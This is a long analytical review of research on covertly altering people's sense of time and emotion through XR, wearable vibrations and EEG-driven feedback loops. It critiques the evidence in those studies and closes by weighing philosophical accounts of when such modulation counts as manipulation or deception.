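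The changes in time perception were short-lived, as Vatakis told CORDIS, and the farm experiment gives some idea of how long they lasted. Before and after each pest attack, volunteers tried to produce intervals of 3, 5 and 7 seconds in random order. When Picard averaged all three attempts, the stimuli had no detectable effect. Picard then analysed only the first attempt after each attack. In threatening rounds with stimuli, people produced shorter intervals than before the attack, a sign that time felt longer. Rounds without stimuli showed no such significant change.

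This effect appeared only in the second analysis, and a significant change in one condition but not in another is weak evidence that the two conditions differ. If the effect is real, it faded within seconds. That would matter less if the system could leave the stimulus on, but the person might then get used to it, and the system would have to keep measuring for as long as the effect was needed.

### Reading time from the pulse and skin

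The first systems for detecting a person's sense of time from their body classified it as either fast or slow. *EEG-Based Prediction of Perceptual Timing Errors in Virtual Reality* (Niknam, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Orlandic, Valdes and Atienza, who used wearable sensors to record signals from 18 people as they watched emotional film clips and did mental tasks. The program that classified their sense of time scored 77.1 per cent on F1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

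Aust and colleagues moved from the laboratory to a Greek military airport, where twelve professional air traffic controllers each handled four training flights. The flights involved one or two helicopters, and the controllers worked in Greek or English while a wearable device recorded their pulse, skin conductance and temperature. Sessions averaged about three minutes. After each one, the controllers rated how fast time had passed, and the researchers used the ratings to class 26 sessions as slow and 22 as fast. They then trained eleven kinds of classifier on data from eleven controllers and tested them on the twelfth, repeating this until they had tested on each controller.

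The best classifier was right about 38 of the 48 sessions, or 79 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for always answering "slow". It had no earlier data from the person it was judging, which made the test harder. But its accuracy would probably be lower elsewhere, because this was the best of eleven results from a small dataset, and the researchers had adjusted each classifier by hand to perform as well as possible.

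The classifier may also have detected workload rather than the controllers' sense of time. Most controllers felt that time passed slowly with one helicopter and quickly with two, so a program that detected only how hard they were working would have seemed to detect their sense of time. Aust and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings correlated with workload and that skin conductance, their most useful signal, is a standard sign of it. If the program was detecting only workload, it would probably report that time was passing quickly for a worker who was busy but still felt the day drag.

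A later ChronoPilot experiment, *Classifying Subjective Time Perception in a Multi-robot Control Scenario Using Eye-tracking Information* (2025), used eye movements instead. The researchers tried to keep their classifiers from relying on clues such as the number of moving robots or the length of the session. A brief set-up phase that adjusted the model to the individual user improved the results significantly. A new user might therefore have to rate their own sense of time for a while before the system could estimate it from their eye movements.

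A two-class output also has no category for time passing at an ordinary pace, so a simple feedback loop would always make a correction. The readings are also slow. The air traffic classifier used a whole session of data, and the 2021 system used 45-second slices. If a stimulus changes the sense of time for only ten seconds, readings like these will arrive too late to guide it.

### Brain patterns for long and short estimates

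EEG is faster. Niknam and colleagues' 42-event experiment produced 1,386 recordings. The team sorted them by whether the person had overestimated the event's length, underestimated it, or judged it correctly to within a tenth of a second. They then compared the strength of the brain's rhythms, from delta (the slowest) to gamma (the fastest).

| Judgment | Recordings | Rhythms that stood out | Suggested state of mind |
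|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | 337 | Delta and theta, below 8 Hz | Drowsy and disengaged, with attention free for time |
| Correct | 263 | Alpha and the slower part of beta | Calm but alert |
| Too short | 786 | The faster part of beta, and gamma, above 20 Hz | Mentally busy or emotionally aroused |

The interpretations in the last column fit the attentional gate model, since a busy mind pays less attention to time.

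Overestimates and underestimates differed significantly in every band except alpha, with a large difference in theta (Cohen's d = 1.28). Correct estimates differed significantly from overestimates only in beta. Alpha did not differ significantly between the three groups, although Niknam and colleagues include it in the signature of a correct estimate. The limited difference between correct estimates and overestimates is a problem for a control loop, which must distinguish the two to stop at the right point.

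What people saw or heard could also have influenced the patterns. For example, people strongly underestimated how long the blank screen lasted, but looking at nothing affects the EEG whether or not it changes the sense of time. Niknam and colleagues report that the signatures held across individuals, types of display and durations, which counts against this explanation. But the fast rhythms were missing from the two-second events, apparently because the brain's first reaction to any new stimulus hid them for about a second. The signatures are also averages over hundreds of recordings, whereas a working system would have to judge from one or a few.

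### How large is an error of 0.25?

Niknam and colleagues used the same recordings to train neural networks to predict the size of each timing error as well as its direction. They tried 27 combinations of network, signal analysis and sample size, and tested each on 270 samples held out from training. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true scores, was 0.25.

The score here is the normalized estimation error, so 0.25 means a quarter of the event's true duration. If the networks were equally accurate at every length, their average miss would be:

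- 0.5 seconds for a 2-second event
- 1 second for a 4-second event
- 1.5 seconds for a 6-second event.

The paper gives smaller figures, about 0.3 seconds for 2-second events and 0.8 seconds for 6-second ones, which seem to come from a conversion mistake. Most scores lay between −0.75 and 1, a range of 1.75, and 0.25 is about 14 per cent of that range. Applying that percentage to a 6-second event gives 0.84 seconds. But it is a share of the score range, not of the event's length, so the correct figure is 1.5 seconds.

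This error is large compared with the effects that a loop would have to control. For a 6-second event, the usual shift of 5 to 25 per cent is 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. If a stimulus made the event seem to last 5.4 seconds, a reading with an average error would be either 3.9 or 6.9 seconds. The higher reading would wrongly suggest that the stimulus had made time seem longer.

If the errors were random and independent, averaging 25 readings would reduce the typical error to about a fifth of its size, or 0.3 seconds. But 25 six-second events take two and a half minutes, and averaging can't remove an error that the model makes consistently about a particular person.

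The fairest test of the networks would compare them with a predictor that ignores the brain data and always guesses the average score. Niknam and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they do report that the networks' mean squared error was 0.11. Always guessing the average gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the scores, so the networks did better only if the standard deviation of the test scores was more than √0.11, or about 0.33.

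A rough calculation suggests the advantage may be small. The test set had nearly equal numbers of underestimates, correct estimates and overestimates. Suppose the underestimates were spread evenly between −0.75 and 0, and the overestimates between 0 and 1. Always guessing zero would miss by an average of 0.375 for underestimates, almost nothing for correct estimates and 0.5 for overestimates. The overall average would be 0.29, and the networks' 0.25 is only slightly better. If small errors were more common than large ones, as they usually are, guessing zero would do better and might match the networks.

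Niknam and colleagues say that their networks' predictions follow the general trend of the data but vary less than the real scores. The networks probably learned something, but it's hard to say how much of it came from the EEG, because their inputs also included the type of display and the true length of the event, both of which were related to people's errors in the original experiment. Comparing them with a network given only those two inputs would have shown what the EEG added. The researchers also appear to have divided the data by recording rather than by person. If so, the networks had already trained on other recordings from the people in the test. The model is a reasonable first attempt at a hard problem, but it is not yet reliable enough to use in a loop.

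### When the reading is wrong

In the air traffic study, the best classifier was right about at least three of four sessions for eleven of the twelve controllers, but wrong about all four for the other. When that controller felt time drag, the program classified it as passing quickly. Aust and colleagues conclude that this controller's body responded differently. With a smaller set of measurements, the program got three of the controller's four sessions right, but overall accuracy fell slightly to 77 per cent, and for another controller it was only 50 per cent.

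In a closed loop, a consistent mistake of this kind does more harm than a random one. Suppose that time feels 8 units too slow on some scale, and that each correction removes half of the deviation the system measures. With correct readings, the deviation shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If the readings have the right size but the wrong direction, it grows to 12, then 18, then 27, because each correction makes the problem worse and the next correction is larger. Pope and colleagues deliberately created this instability when they reversed the feedback in their experiments on automation. With today's weak stimuli, the deviation would soon stop growing, so the user would probably be uncomfortable but not in danger. A system powerful enough to help someone a lot could also make their problem much worse.

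A system can misread a person's state even when its sensors are accurate, because one bodily change can have several causes. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (Lin, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 papers on XR and emotion, notes that a raised heart rate may mean anxiety during therapy and excitement during a game. The review by Li, Zhu and colleagues includes a horror game that uses EEG and skin conductance to set its difficulty. Its players presumably want to be frightened, so a system that interpreted their arousal as distress and calmed them down would spoil the game.

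Even researchers with complete data can find such signals ambiguous in hindsight. In the farm experiment, skin conductance responses became significantly less frequent after an attack, but only in rounds with stimuli. Picard notes that the stimuli may have helped people calm down afterwards, or may have made the attack itself more stressful. These explanations would call for opposite responses from a controller. The controller could ask the volunteer which is right, but it can't easily do this if it is meant to work unnoticed.

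Movement also makes a person's state harder to read. Aust and colleagues warn that walking around can corrupt a worker's pulse readings, and Beyeler describes reliable decoding of mental states in natural conditions as an open challenge. The EEG signatures came from volunteers who sat as still as they could, which a production-line worker can't do.

### Why a loop needs a sham

ChronoPilot's final step, checking whether the volunteer has returned to the baseline, is useful for running the loop but can't show that the loop works. Suppose a volunteer's heart rate jumps when the pests appear, the system starts a slow visual pulse, and half a minute later the heart rate is back to normal. A heart rate that has just jumped will usually fall again without help, so the visual pulse may have had no effect. A closed loop acts when someone is far from their baseline, which is also when they are most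 likely to move back towards it on their own.

For that, researchers need people who go through the same task under other conditions:

- With no stimulation, to find out whether the stimuli do anything.
- With a fixed programme of stimuli, to find out whether adapting them is worth the trouble.
- With a sham loop, in which the stimuli look or feel the same but follow random numbers or an old recording. This shows whether the connection to the person's own state matters.

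*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) shows how much sham feedback can change a study's conclusion. Twenty-two sighted people wore a headset that simulated the very coarse vision of an eye implant, and searched a virtual desk for named objects. They did 20 trials without feedback, 90 training trials, and then another 20 without. After each training trial, a coloured screen showed a rating of their engagement, from "Crystal Clear" to "Drifting". The rating was random for 10 people and based on their own EEG for the other 12, using the engagement ratio from Pope's flight-deck research.

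People became much more accurate at pointing their heads towards the object, and by almost the same amount whether the feedback was real or random. Their average error fell from 17.8 to 10.7 degrees with real feedback and from 15.2 to 8.3 degrees with random feedback. The obvious explanation is that everyone got better with practice, which would have looked like a success for the loop without the random-feedback group. Real feedback did not raise the engagement score either. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and a single session may be too short for people to learn from such feedback. The experiment also tested information that people could choose to act on, not a stimulus that worked on them directly.

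*A neuroadaptive interface shows intentional control alters the experience of time* (Spapé, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on subjective time. Participants watched a field of stars in virtual reality while imagining either running faster and faster or standing still. A program classified which they were imagining from their EEG, with about 82 per cent accuracy on the calibration data. In some trials the stars sped up when the program detected running, and in others they drifted at a constant, slow pace. In sham trials, the researchers told participants that the stars would respond to their imagination, but replayed the movement from an earlier trial.

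The first experiment used intervals of 8, 18 and 30 seconds. Imagining running added 1.3 seconds to people's estimates of duration, whether or not the stars responded. The responsive stars did not significantly change those estimates, but they made time feel faster, raising the average rating from 39 to 56 on a 100-point scale.

The second experiment lasted longer, with five-minute trials in which people could switch between running and standing as they liked. These were the average ratings, each out of 100:

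| Star field | How fast time passed | How much control people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person's EEG | 45 | 47 |
| Sham | 42 | 36 |
| Constant, slow pace | 17 | 11 |

The loop had a large effect on how fast time seemed to pass when compared with the slow stars, but no significant effect in either experiment when compared with the sham. Most of the change must therefore have come from something the real and sham loops shared, such as faster stars or people's belief that they controlled them. Spapé and colleagues favour belief, because people who felt more in control also felt that time passed faster, and this relationship accounted for the differences between conditions better than star speed did. That evidence is only a correlation between two ratings by the same person, and someone enjoying the task might have given both high ratings.

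The vibrating devices for ADHD gave a similar result, since vibrations linked to the wearer's heart did no better than fixed patterns. These experiments are too small to prove that responding to a person's state is useless, and none tested a loop that adjusts stimuli to hold someone's sense of time at a target. But given these results, anyone who wants to collect brain or heart data for this purpose should have to show that it helps. If a recording works as well, an operator could get the same effect without measuring anyone. In the star experiments, though, the recording may have worked only because people were wrong about what was moving the stars.

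## What makes a change covert, and whether it has to be

In the star experiments, people who watched a recording could see the stars and were wrong only about whether their own brains were moving them. A visitor to a virtual room where the sun runs slightly fast may not notice any change. Both cases are covert, but the first hides the cause of what people see, while the second can hide the change itself. A system may depend on one kind of ignorance without needing the other.

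### Four things a person may not know

In covert modulation, the person is unaware of at least one of the following:

- that a stimulus is present, as when a virtual scene turns too slowly for anyone in it to notice
- that the stimulus affects them, as when a shopper hears a store's music but doesn't know that it makes the visit feel shorter
- that a system adjusts the stimulus to their body, as when a viewer takes VirtualTimes's drifting stars for a recording, although they follow the viewer's EEG
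- what the change is for, as when a factory hands out wristbands to reduce stress and then sets them to raise output.

People can know about some of these and not others. The volunteers who wore Doppel before a speech felt it vibrate, so they knew about the stimulus. They didn't know what it did or why they were wearing it, because they had been given what Royal Holloway's *Wearing a heart on your sleeve* calls a cover story about measuring blood pressure. The vibration kept to a fixed rate, so there was no feedback loop to hide.

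Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, separate not knowing of a manipulation from being unable to perceive it. They write about perceptual manipulations, XR techniques that alter perception so as to steer a person's physical movements, but the distinction applies just as well to changes in how something feels. It gives four combinations:

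| | The person knows about it | The person does not know about it |
|---|---|---|
| They can perceive it | A user sets a wristband to a slow, calming beat | A volunteer feels the same beat and thinks it is a blood pressure reading |
| They cannot perceive it | A walker has heard that the virtual scene will rotate, but can't see it happen | Nobody has told the walker |

An operator can explain the technique to walkers before the session starts, but they still can't tell when the scene is turning or by how much, because the rotation is too slow for them to sense. Tseng and colleagues add that even someone who has agreed to the technique may not know its purpose, since a malicious program could pass for an ordinary one.

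### Redirected walking and the threshold of notice

Redirected walking lets people explore a virtual world larger than the room they are in. As someone walks straight ahead in the virtual world, software slowly rotates the scene around them. They unintentionally turn with it to keep heading for a virtual door, and so walk in a curve across the real floor. Software can also make their steps and turns larger or smaller in the virtual world than they really are. Researchers call the ratio of virtual movement to real movement the gain.

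A detection threshold is the largest change that people can't reliably notice. To find it, experimenters have volunteers walk a path and then say whether it bent left or right, with no option to answer "don't know". Someone who can't tell will be right half the time. By convention, the threshold is the point at which they are right 75 per cent of the time. If they sense the bend on some walks and guess on the rest, then:

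share correct = share sensed + ½ × (1 − share sensed)

At the threshold, where people answer correctly 75 per cent of the time, they may notice the change half the time. This is a looser standard than the word "imperceptible" suggests.

Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola (2025), in *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR*, collect the published thresholds, including these:

| Movement | Range that people can't reliably notice | What it allows |
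|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards | Gain of 0.86 to 1.26 | 10 metres of real walking can look like 8.6 to 12.6 metres |
| Turning on the spot, in a headset with a wide view | Gain of 0.67 to 1.44 | A 90-degree turn can look like anything from 60 to 130 degrees |
| Walking a straight virtual path | Real path curves with a radius above 22 metres (2010 estimate) | An endless straight walk fits in a circle 44 metres across |

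The figure for curved paths is not settled. One 2016 experiment produced two estimates, 11.6 and 6.4 metres, depending on the method of calculation. *ARC* (2021), which presents a method for redirecting people around obstacles, notes that there is no consensus on which thresholds to use and that they may differ greatly between people. Coles and colleagues cite evidence that people absorbed in a task miss larger changes than they otherwise would, and that people who are more sensitive to sensation in general notice smaller ones. Some users will therefore notice a setting that is covert for most.

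Volunteers in threshold experiments know that the path may bend and are trying to detect it, but below the threshold they mostly fail. So an operator could tell every user about redirected walking in advance and it should still work. However, Coles and colleagues report that thresholds are related to people's earlier exposure to such gains, so experienced users might need different settings.

The technique doesn't have to be imperceptible. When subtle rotation can't prevent a collision, many systems ask the user to stop and turn around, and rotate the scene so that half a turn in the room looks like a full one. Coles and colleagues also cite three teams who found that users accept changes they can clearly notice. In one of these studies, the limit was the point where people stopped feeling present in the virtual world.

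Redirected walking is a favourable case because it acts on the control of movement, which a person's opinions about the scene probably affect little. Anxiety and boredom may depend more on what people think is happening to them. The stimuli that changed the sense of time in Niknam and Shirai's experiments, such as progress bars and pulses on the wrist, were easy to see or feel, so an operator who wanted to use them covertly would have to hide their effect.

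### Mindless computing

Most technology for changing behaviour gives people information about themselves, such as their step count, and relies on them to act on it. People often go back to their old habits once they stop monitoring themselves. *Mindless computing* (Adams, Costa and colleagues, 2015) proposed technologies that influence behaviour subtly instead. The aim, according to Costa's project summary, also called *Mindless Computing*, was technology that doesn't need the user's conscious awareness to work.

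A technology that works without the user's awareness may or may not keep working once the user is aware of it. A sleeping pill, for example, doesn't need the patient's awareness, but it still works on someone who has read the leaflet. The idea of mindless computing leaves open whether awareness would stop the technology from working, and its two prototypes probably differ in this respect.

The Mindless Plate creates a visual illusion that changes how large a portion of food appears. Visual illusions tend to persist even when the viewer knows about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other, and one line still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. A diner who knew about the plate would probably still see a bigger portion, but could decide to take more food anyway, so the illusion might no longer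 influence how much they ate.

The other prototype is a phone application that alters the pitch of a person's voice and plays it back through headphones as they speak. A later project, *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, built on the theory that people judge their own feelings partly by observing their own behaviour. People who heard themselves in a calmer tone during conflicts with a partner felt less anxious, and people who heard themselves at a lower pitch in heated debates felt more powerful. If the theory is right, the effect depends on people taking the altered voice as evidence of how they feel, and someone who knows that software is producing the calm tone has a reason to discount it.

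### What wearers believed about the heartbeat

The wristbands that imitate a heartbeat raise the same question, and researchers varied what they told wearers about them. The simplest theory is that wearers mistake the slow beat for their own pulse and conclude that they are calm. A rival theory is entrainment, in which the body's rhythms drift towards an outside rhythm whatever the person believes. A gentle, regular vibration may also just be soothing or distracting. Telling wearers the truth about the device should spoil the effect only if the first theory is correct.

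EmotionCheck's experiment came close to testing this. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a review of 25 studies, describe how 67 students faced a presentation in one of four conditions:

| Vibration | Explanation | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | Higher than with the false heartbeat |
| The wearer's real heart rate | Heartbeat | Higher than with the false heartbeat |
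| A steady 60 beats a minute | Heartbeat (false) | Lowest |
| A steady 60 beats a minute | None | No significant difference reported from any other group |

The false heartbeat did better than both no vibration (p = 0.014) and the real heart rate (p = 0.018). The real heart rate presumably did worse because it made nervous students aware that their hearts were racing. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the belief, because the vibration was identical and only the explanation differed. Sun and colleagues list no significant difference between those two rows.

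The explanation may still have made a difference. With about 17 students in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, of roughly one standard deviation. The unexplained vibration also didn't work significantly better than no vibration, so the result is consistent with the belief causing most of the vibration's effect or none of it.

Older experiments in the same review suggest, though not consistently, that false feedback works because people believe it. In the 1960s Stuart Valins showed men photographs of seminude women while playing recorded sounds that he told them were their own heartbeats. Men rated the women as more attractive when the "heartbeat" changed, and ratings were lower among men who thought the sounds were just noise. Stern and colleagues later found that when people thought the sounds had nothing to do with their hearts, faster sounds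 raised ratings only if the experimenters had asked them to pay attention. In an experiment by Hirschman and colleagues, faster sounds raised ratings, and what people were told about the sounds made no significant difference.

Zhao, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention*, describe two earlier experiments with the technique. In the first laboratory experiment, apparently EmotionCheck's, the researchers falsely told participants that the vibration was their real heart rate. In the double-blind follow-up, apparently BoostMeUp's experiment with maths tests, they said that it might or might not be.

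Costa reports that the slow vibration still reduced anxiety and improved scores. It also increased heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which tends to rise when the calming branch of the nervous system is more active. So the calming effect doesn't seem to require a false statement about the pulse. The Doppel result supports this, since its wearers thought they were having their blood pressure taken. But people told "may or may not" can still come to believe that the vibration is their pulse. Costa says that wearers who aren't thinking about the vibration take it for their own pulse, which suggests that many do.

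Zhao and colleagues then tried the method on craving, with 26 people who drank at risky levels. All of them held an alcoholic drink of their choice, sniffed it repeatedly and imagined drinking it. Half also felt taps from an Apple Watch, 30 per cent slower than their heart rate. The researchers told this group that the taps helped to check the sensors and might or might not match their heart rate. Craving rose by about two points less on a ten-point scale in the group with taps, while anxiety did not differ between the groups. Heart rate variability stayed lower in the group with taps, the reverse of the BoostMeUp result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the vibration stabilises the body's response, whichever way it would otherwise have changed. That is possible, but the explanation needs a stricter test because it fits results in both directions.

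These devices also adapt to the wearer less than they seem to. The taps were set 30 per cent below the wearer's heart rate but never went above 65 a minute, a limit they reach when the heart beats 93 times a minute. A student whose pulse is 95 therefore feels the same rhythm as one whose pulse is 120, and the device no longer tracks the heart rate of someone badly frightened.

### Heartbeat studies from 2025

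In *Heartbeat Resonance* (Hassan, Da and colleagues, 2025), 20 people stood in a sealed room while low-frequency sound made them feel a heartbeat in their chests. For comparison, a motor on the wrist simulated the heartbeat by vibrating. Over a minute, the simulated beat became 15 or 30 per cent faster or slower than the person's own. Thirteen of the 20 felt their hearts speed up when the sound was 15 per cent faster, and half felt them slow down when it was 30 per cent slower.

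Their actual heart rates mostly stayed the same. Measured heart rate differed significantly from rest in only one of the eight conditions, and eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Changing what people believe about their pulse therefore seems much easier than changing the pulse itself. This is evidence against entrainment of the heart, at least within a minute. So is the finding that Doppel's wearers became less anxious without their hearts slowing.

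Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, told every participant that a vibration on the wrist would follow their own heartbeat. While watching clips from horror films and comedies, each participant felt their own heartbeat, a recording of a stranger's, or nothing. Among the 26 people in the analysis, the type of feedback had no significant overall effect on how the frightening clips changed their mood. Real feedback appeared to help people who were good at using bodily sensations to calm themselves, but this effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Since neither vibration had a clear effect, the experiment can't show whether belief matters. It does suggest that believing a vibration to be one's own heartbeat isn't enough to calm people, and that the beat may also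 have to be slow.

*Haptic Biofeedback for Wakeful Rest* (Lee, Filpe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a change that people know about. The researchers told 20 people the study's objectives, then had them lie with their eyes closed for five minutes at a time, with a slow vibration on the wrist, hand, forearm or shoulder, or with none. Heart rate was lower with vibration than without it at every site except the hand. People noticed the vibration most easily on the wrist, where it lowered their heart rate but did not make them feel more rested. They did feel more rested with it on the forearm and shoulder. Alpha rhythms in the EEG, which the researchers used as a sign of relaxation, did not change.

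This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run such a device openly. The participants were resting rather than under stress, however, and no group felt a faster or irregular vibration, so the slow rhythm may not have been what mattered. Nor was the loop always active. Lee and colleagues give the formula for the time between pulses:

seconds between pulses = 60 / (0.7 × heart rate, with the heart rate limited to between 40 and 65)

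Everyone whose heart beat faster than 65 times a minute therefore felt the same 45.5 pulses a minute. The average heart rate was 71.4, so many participants probably felt a fixed rhythm much of the time.

### Whether disclosure spoils the effect

Researchers have rarely told people the whole truth about a calming heartbeat before testing it, mostly for scientific reasons. After the alcohol experiment, Zhao and colleagues told participants that they had hidden its purpose to get natural responses "without people expecting the vibration would affect them". People who expect a device to calm them may feel calmer for that reason alone, which makes it hard to tell what the device adds. Secrecy removes the effect of expectation from an experiment, but there is no need to remove it in ordinary use, where disclosure might make the device more calming.

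Research on placebos gives some support for this. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave people with irritable bowel syndrome pills, telling them that the pills were placebos and that placebos can produce real improvement. After three weeks, 59 per cent reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of those who received no pills. The volunteers had signed up for a study of mind and body and rated their own symptoms, so some of the difference may reflect enthusiasm. But the study shows that a treatment that works through expectation doesn't always require deception.

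Nudges offer a second comparison, because they can still work when disclosed. A nudge steers a choice without removing any options, for instance by making one option the default. George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care with a default already selected, and told them about the default either before or after they chose. The defaults still influenced their choices. A default may work because it saves effort or looks like a recommendation, and it can still do both after people are told about it.

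Neither finding transfers directly to a wristband or a headset. Kaptchuk's patients learned that their treatment might help, and Loewenstein's volunteers learned of an influence on a choice they could still change. A student who learns that a vibration is "30 per cent slower than your pulse, to make you feel calmer" is promised help but also given a reason to stop believing the signal. It is an open question which would matter more, but it would not be hard to test. An experimenter could give three groups the same slow vibration, telling one the truth, another that it is their pulse, and the third nothing. A fourth group would feel no vibration. EmotionCheck's experiment included all of these groups except the one told the truth. Detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups would require about 64 people in each.

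### Which changes could be made in the open

Techniques that work below the threshold of perception lose little effectiveness when disclosed, because knowing about them doesn't make them perceptible. An operator can explain redirected walking once, at the start, instead of alerting the user each time the scene rotates. Constant alerts would draw attention to the technique and might break the sense of being in a virtual world.

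Systems could also disclose their use of absorbing tasks and music without losing much of their effect. People already choose films and playlists because they know what these do to them. The same is probably true of a patient in a slow hospital ward who agrees to wear a headset that makes the afternoon seem to pass faster. Disclosure could change the patient's estimate of the time without changing how long it feels. Someone who knows that a pulsing vibration makes ten seconds feel like nearly twelve can subtract two from their estimate, but the interval may still feel just as long.

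A false clock is at the other extreme, since it would probably lose most of its effect once patients knew it ran slow. The replayed star field may be similar. If Spapé and colleagues are right that time passed faster because people felt in control, telling them they were watching a recording should remove most of the benefit. A real feedback loop could keep the benefit without deception, but it would have to collect brain data.

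The heartbeat wristbands fall between these extremes. The slow vibration worked when wearers were given different explanations for it, including one about blood pressure, so it probably doesn't depend on a particular lie. It's uncertain whether it depends on wearers being mistaken about their own pulse. Until someone compares a disguised wristband with an openly labelled one, operators have no good evidence that secrecy is essential or that an openly labelled device will work just as well.

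Secrecy about purpose is different because it seldom makes a stimulus stronger. It changes how people respond to the result. A shopper who learns that a virtual store speeds up its sun to prolong visits will see the same sun and may still feel that time passed quickly, but can set an alarm before going in.

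## When altering experience is manipulation or deception

Many people would call a store manipulative if it secretly sped up a virtual sun to keep shoppers inside. Fewer would say so of a hospital that did the same to help patients through a long afternoon. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation that might explain the difference, but most concern decisions or beliefs, and a system that makes an afternoon feel shorter may not change either.

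Four examples show where the definitions disagree:

- A clinic plays quiet music in its waiting room so that patients find the wait less tedious.
- An employer secretly slows the clock on a factory wall.
- A lamp above a workbench pulses in a way that makes the same hour feel shorter. The workers can see it but don't know what it does.
- A wristband taps slowly during an exam, and the school has told the student wearing it that the taps are their own pulse.

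### Persuasion, coercion and surroundings

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) contrasts manipulation with two open kinds of influence, persuasion and coercion. Persuasion gives someone reasons to evaluate. Coercion restricts someone's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. A factory manager who needs workers to stay late can explain that an order is urgent or threaten to dismiss anyone who leaves. In both cases, the workers know how the manager is trying to influence them.

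Deception, in the usual sense, means intentionally making someone believe something false. It doesn't require a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the dictionary definition of lying, which requires a false statement, and an employer who slows a clock makes no statement. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone from learning something true is also deception. If it is, an employer who installs the lamp without telling the workers may be deceiving them, even if none of them forms a false belief.

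Surroundings also influence people, mostly without anyone intending it, but that doesn't justify choosing them for a particular effect. Some defenders of nudges argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so choosing what goes there can't be manipulative. A designer could say the same about factory lighting, since any lamp will have some effect on workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. This doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make them late for a job interview.

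*Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) extends the cafeteria example to one arranged differently for every person who walks in. Digital systems can easily personalize in this way. This matters for the lamp because people can learn how a fixed room affects them, partly by comparing their experiences. If each worker's lamp followed that worker's own pulse, they would have much less to compare.

### Hidden influence

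Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "hidden influence", meaning that the manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision-making by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Not knowing something about a modulation therefore matters here only if knowing it would help the person explain their own choice.

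The definition is based on the idea that people can take account of influences they know about. A diner who knows that the smell of bread makes them order more can decide whether to give in. Susser argues that when the influence is hidden, people act for reasons they don't understand and so can't endorse. Klenk and Hancock dispute part of this in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, arguing that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence to show that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

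In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also denies that manipulation has to be hidden. One counterexample, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why companies do it, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

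Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose an employer installs the lamp to make fifty workers stay late, and one of them works out what it does. The employer has treated all fifty the same way but, on this account, has manipulated only forty-nine. Susser and colleagues can answer that the employer tried and failed to manipulate the fiftieth, which seems reasonable, and a failed attempt can still be wrong. The guilt trip and the baby advertisements are harder for them to explain, because neither depends on secrecy. They suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, but the father does not try to hide his.

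### Bypassing reason

On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation. This fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink, though real subliminal messages are almost certainly far weaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the difficulty is how literally to take "bypass". Taken literally, the word excludes guilt trips and nagging, which people do think about. If it covers every influence that isn't rational, dressing well for an interview also counts as manipulation.

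The slowed clock is a difficult case for this account. A worker who sees that the clock reads ten to five and keeps working until it reads five is reasoning well from a false premise. The employer relies on that reasoning, since a worker who ignored the clock and left when they felt tired might leave on time. A defender of the account could reply that false evidence undermines reason without bypassing it. That is plausible, but it turns the account into one about deception.

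### Klenk's alternative

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. An operator acts manipulatively if two things are true:

1. The operator wants a person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. The operator doesn't care whether the method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the first word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care. The father in the guilt trip presumably wants whatever works, whether or not it tells his daughter anything about the dangers of New York.

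This definition explicitly includes feelings, so it applies to experience-altering systems without adjustment. But it also applies to much else. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and suspects that they are often right to do so. On this view, calling a system manipulative describes how it works but does not settle whether it is wrong.

### The argument premise by premise

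The simplest case against experience-altering systems combines the first two accounts:

1. Hidden influence that bypasses a person's reasoning is manipulative.
2. Covert modulation of experience is hidden influence that bypasses a person's reasoning.
3. Therefore, covert modulation of experience is manipulative.

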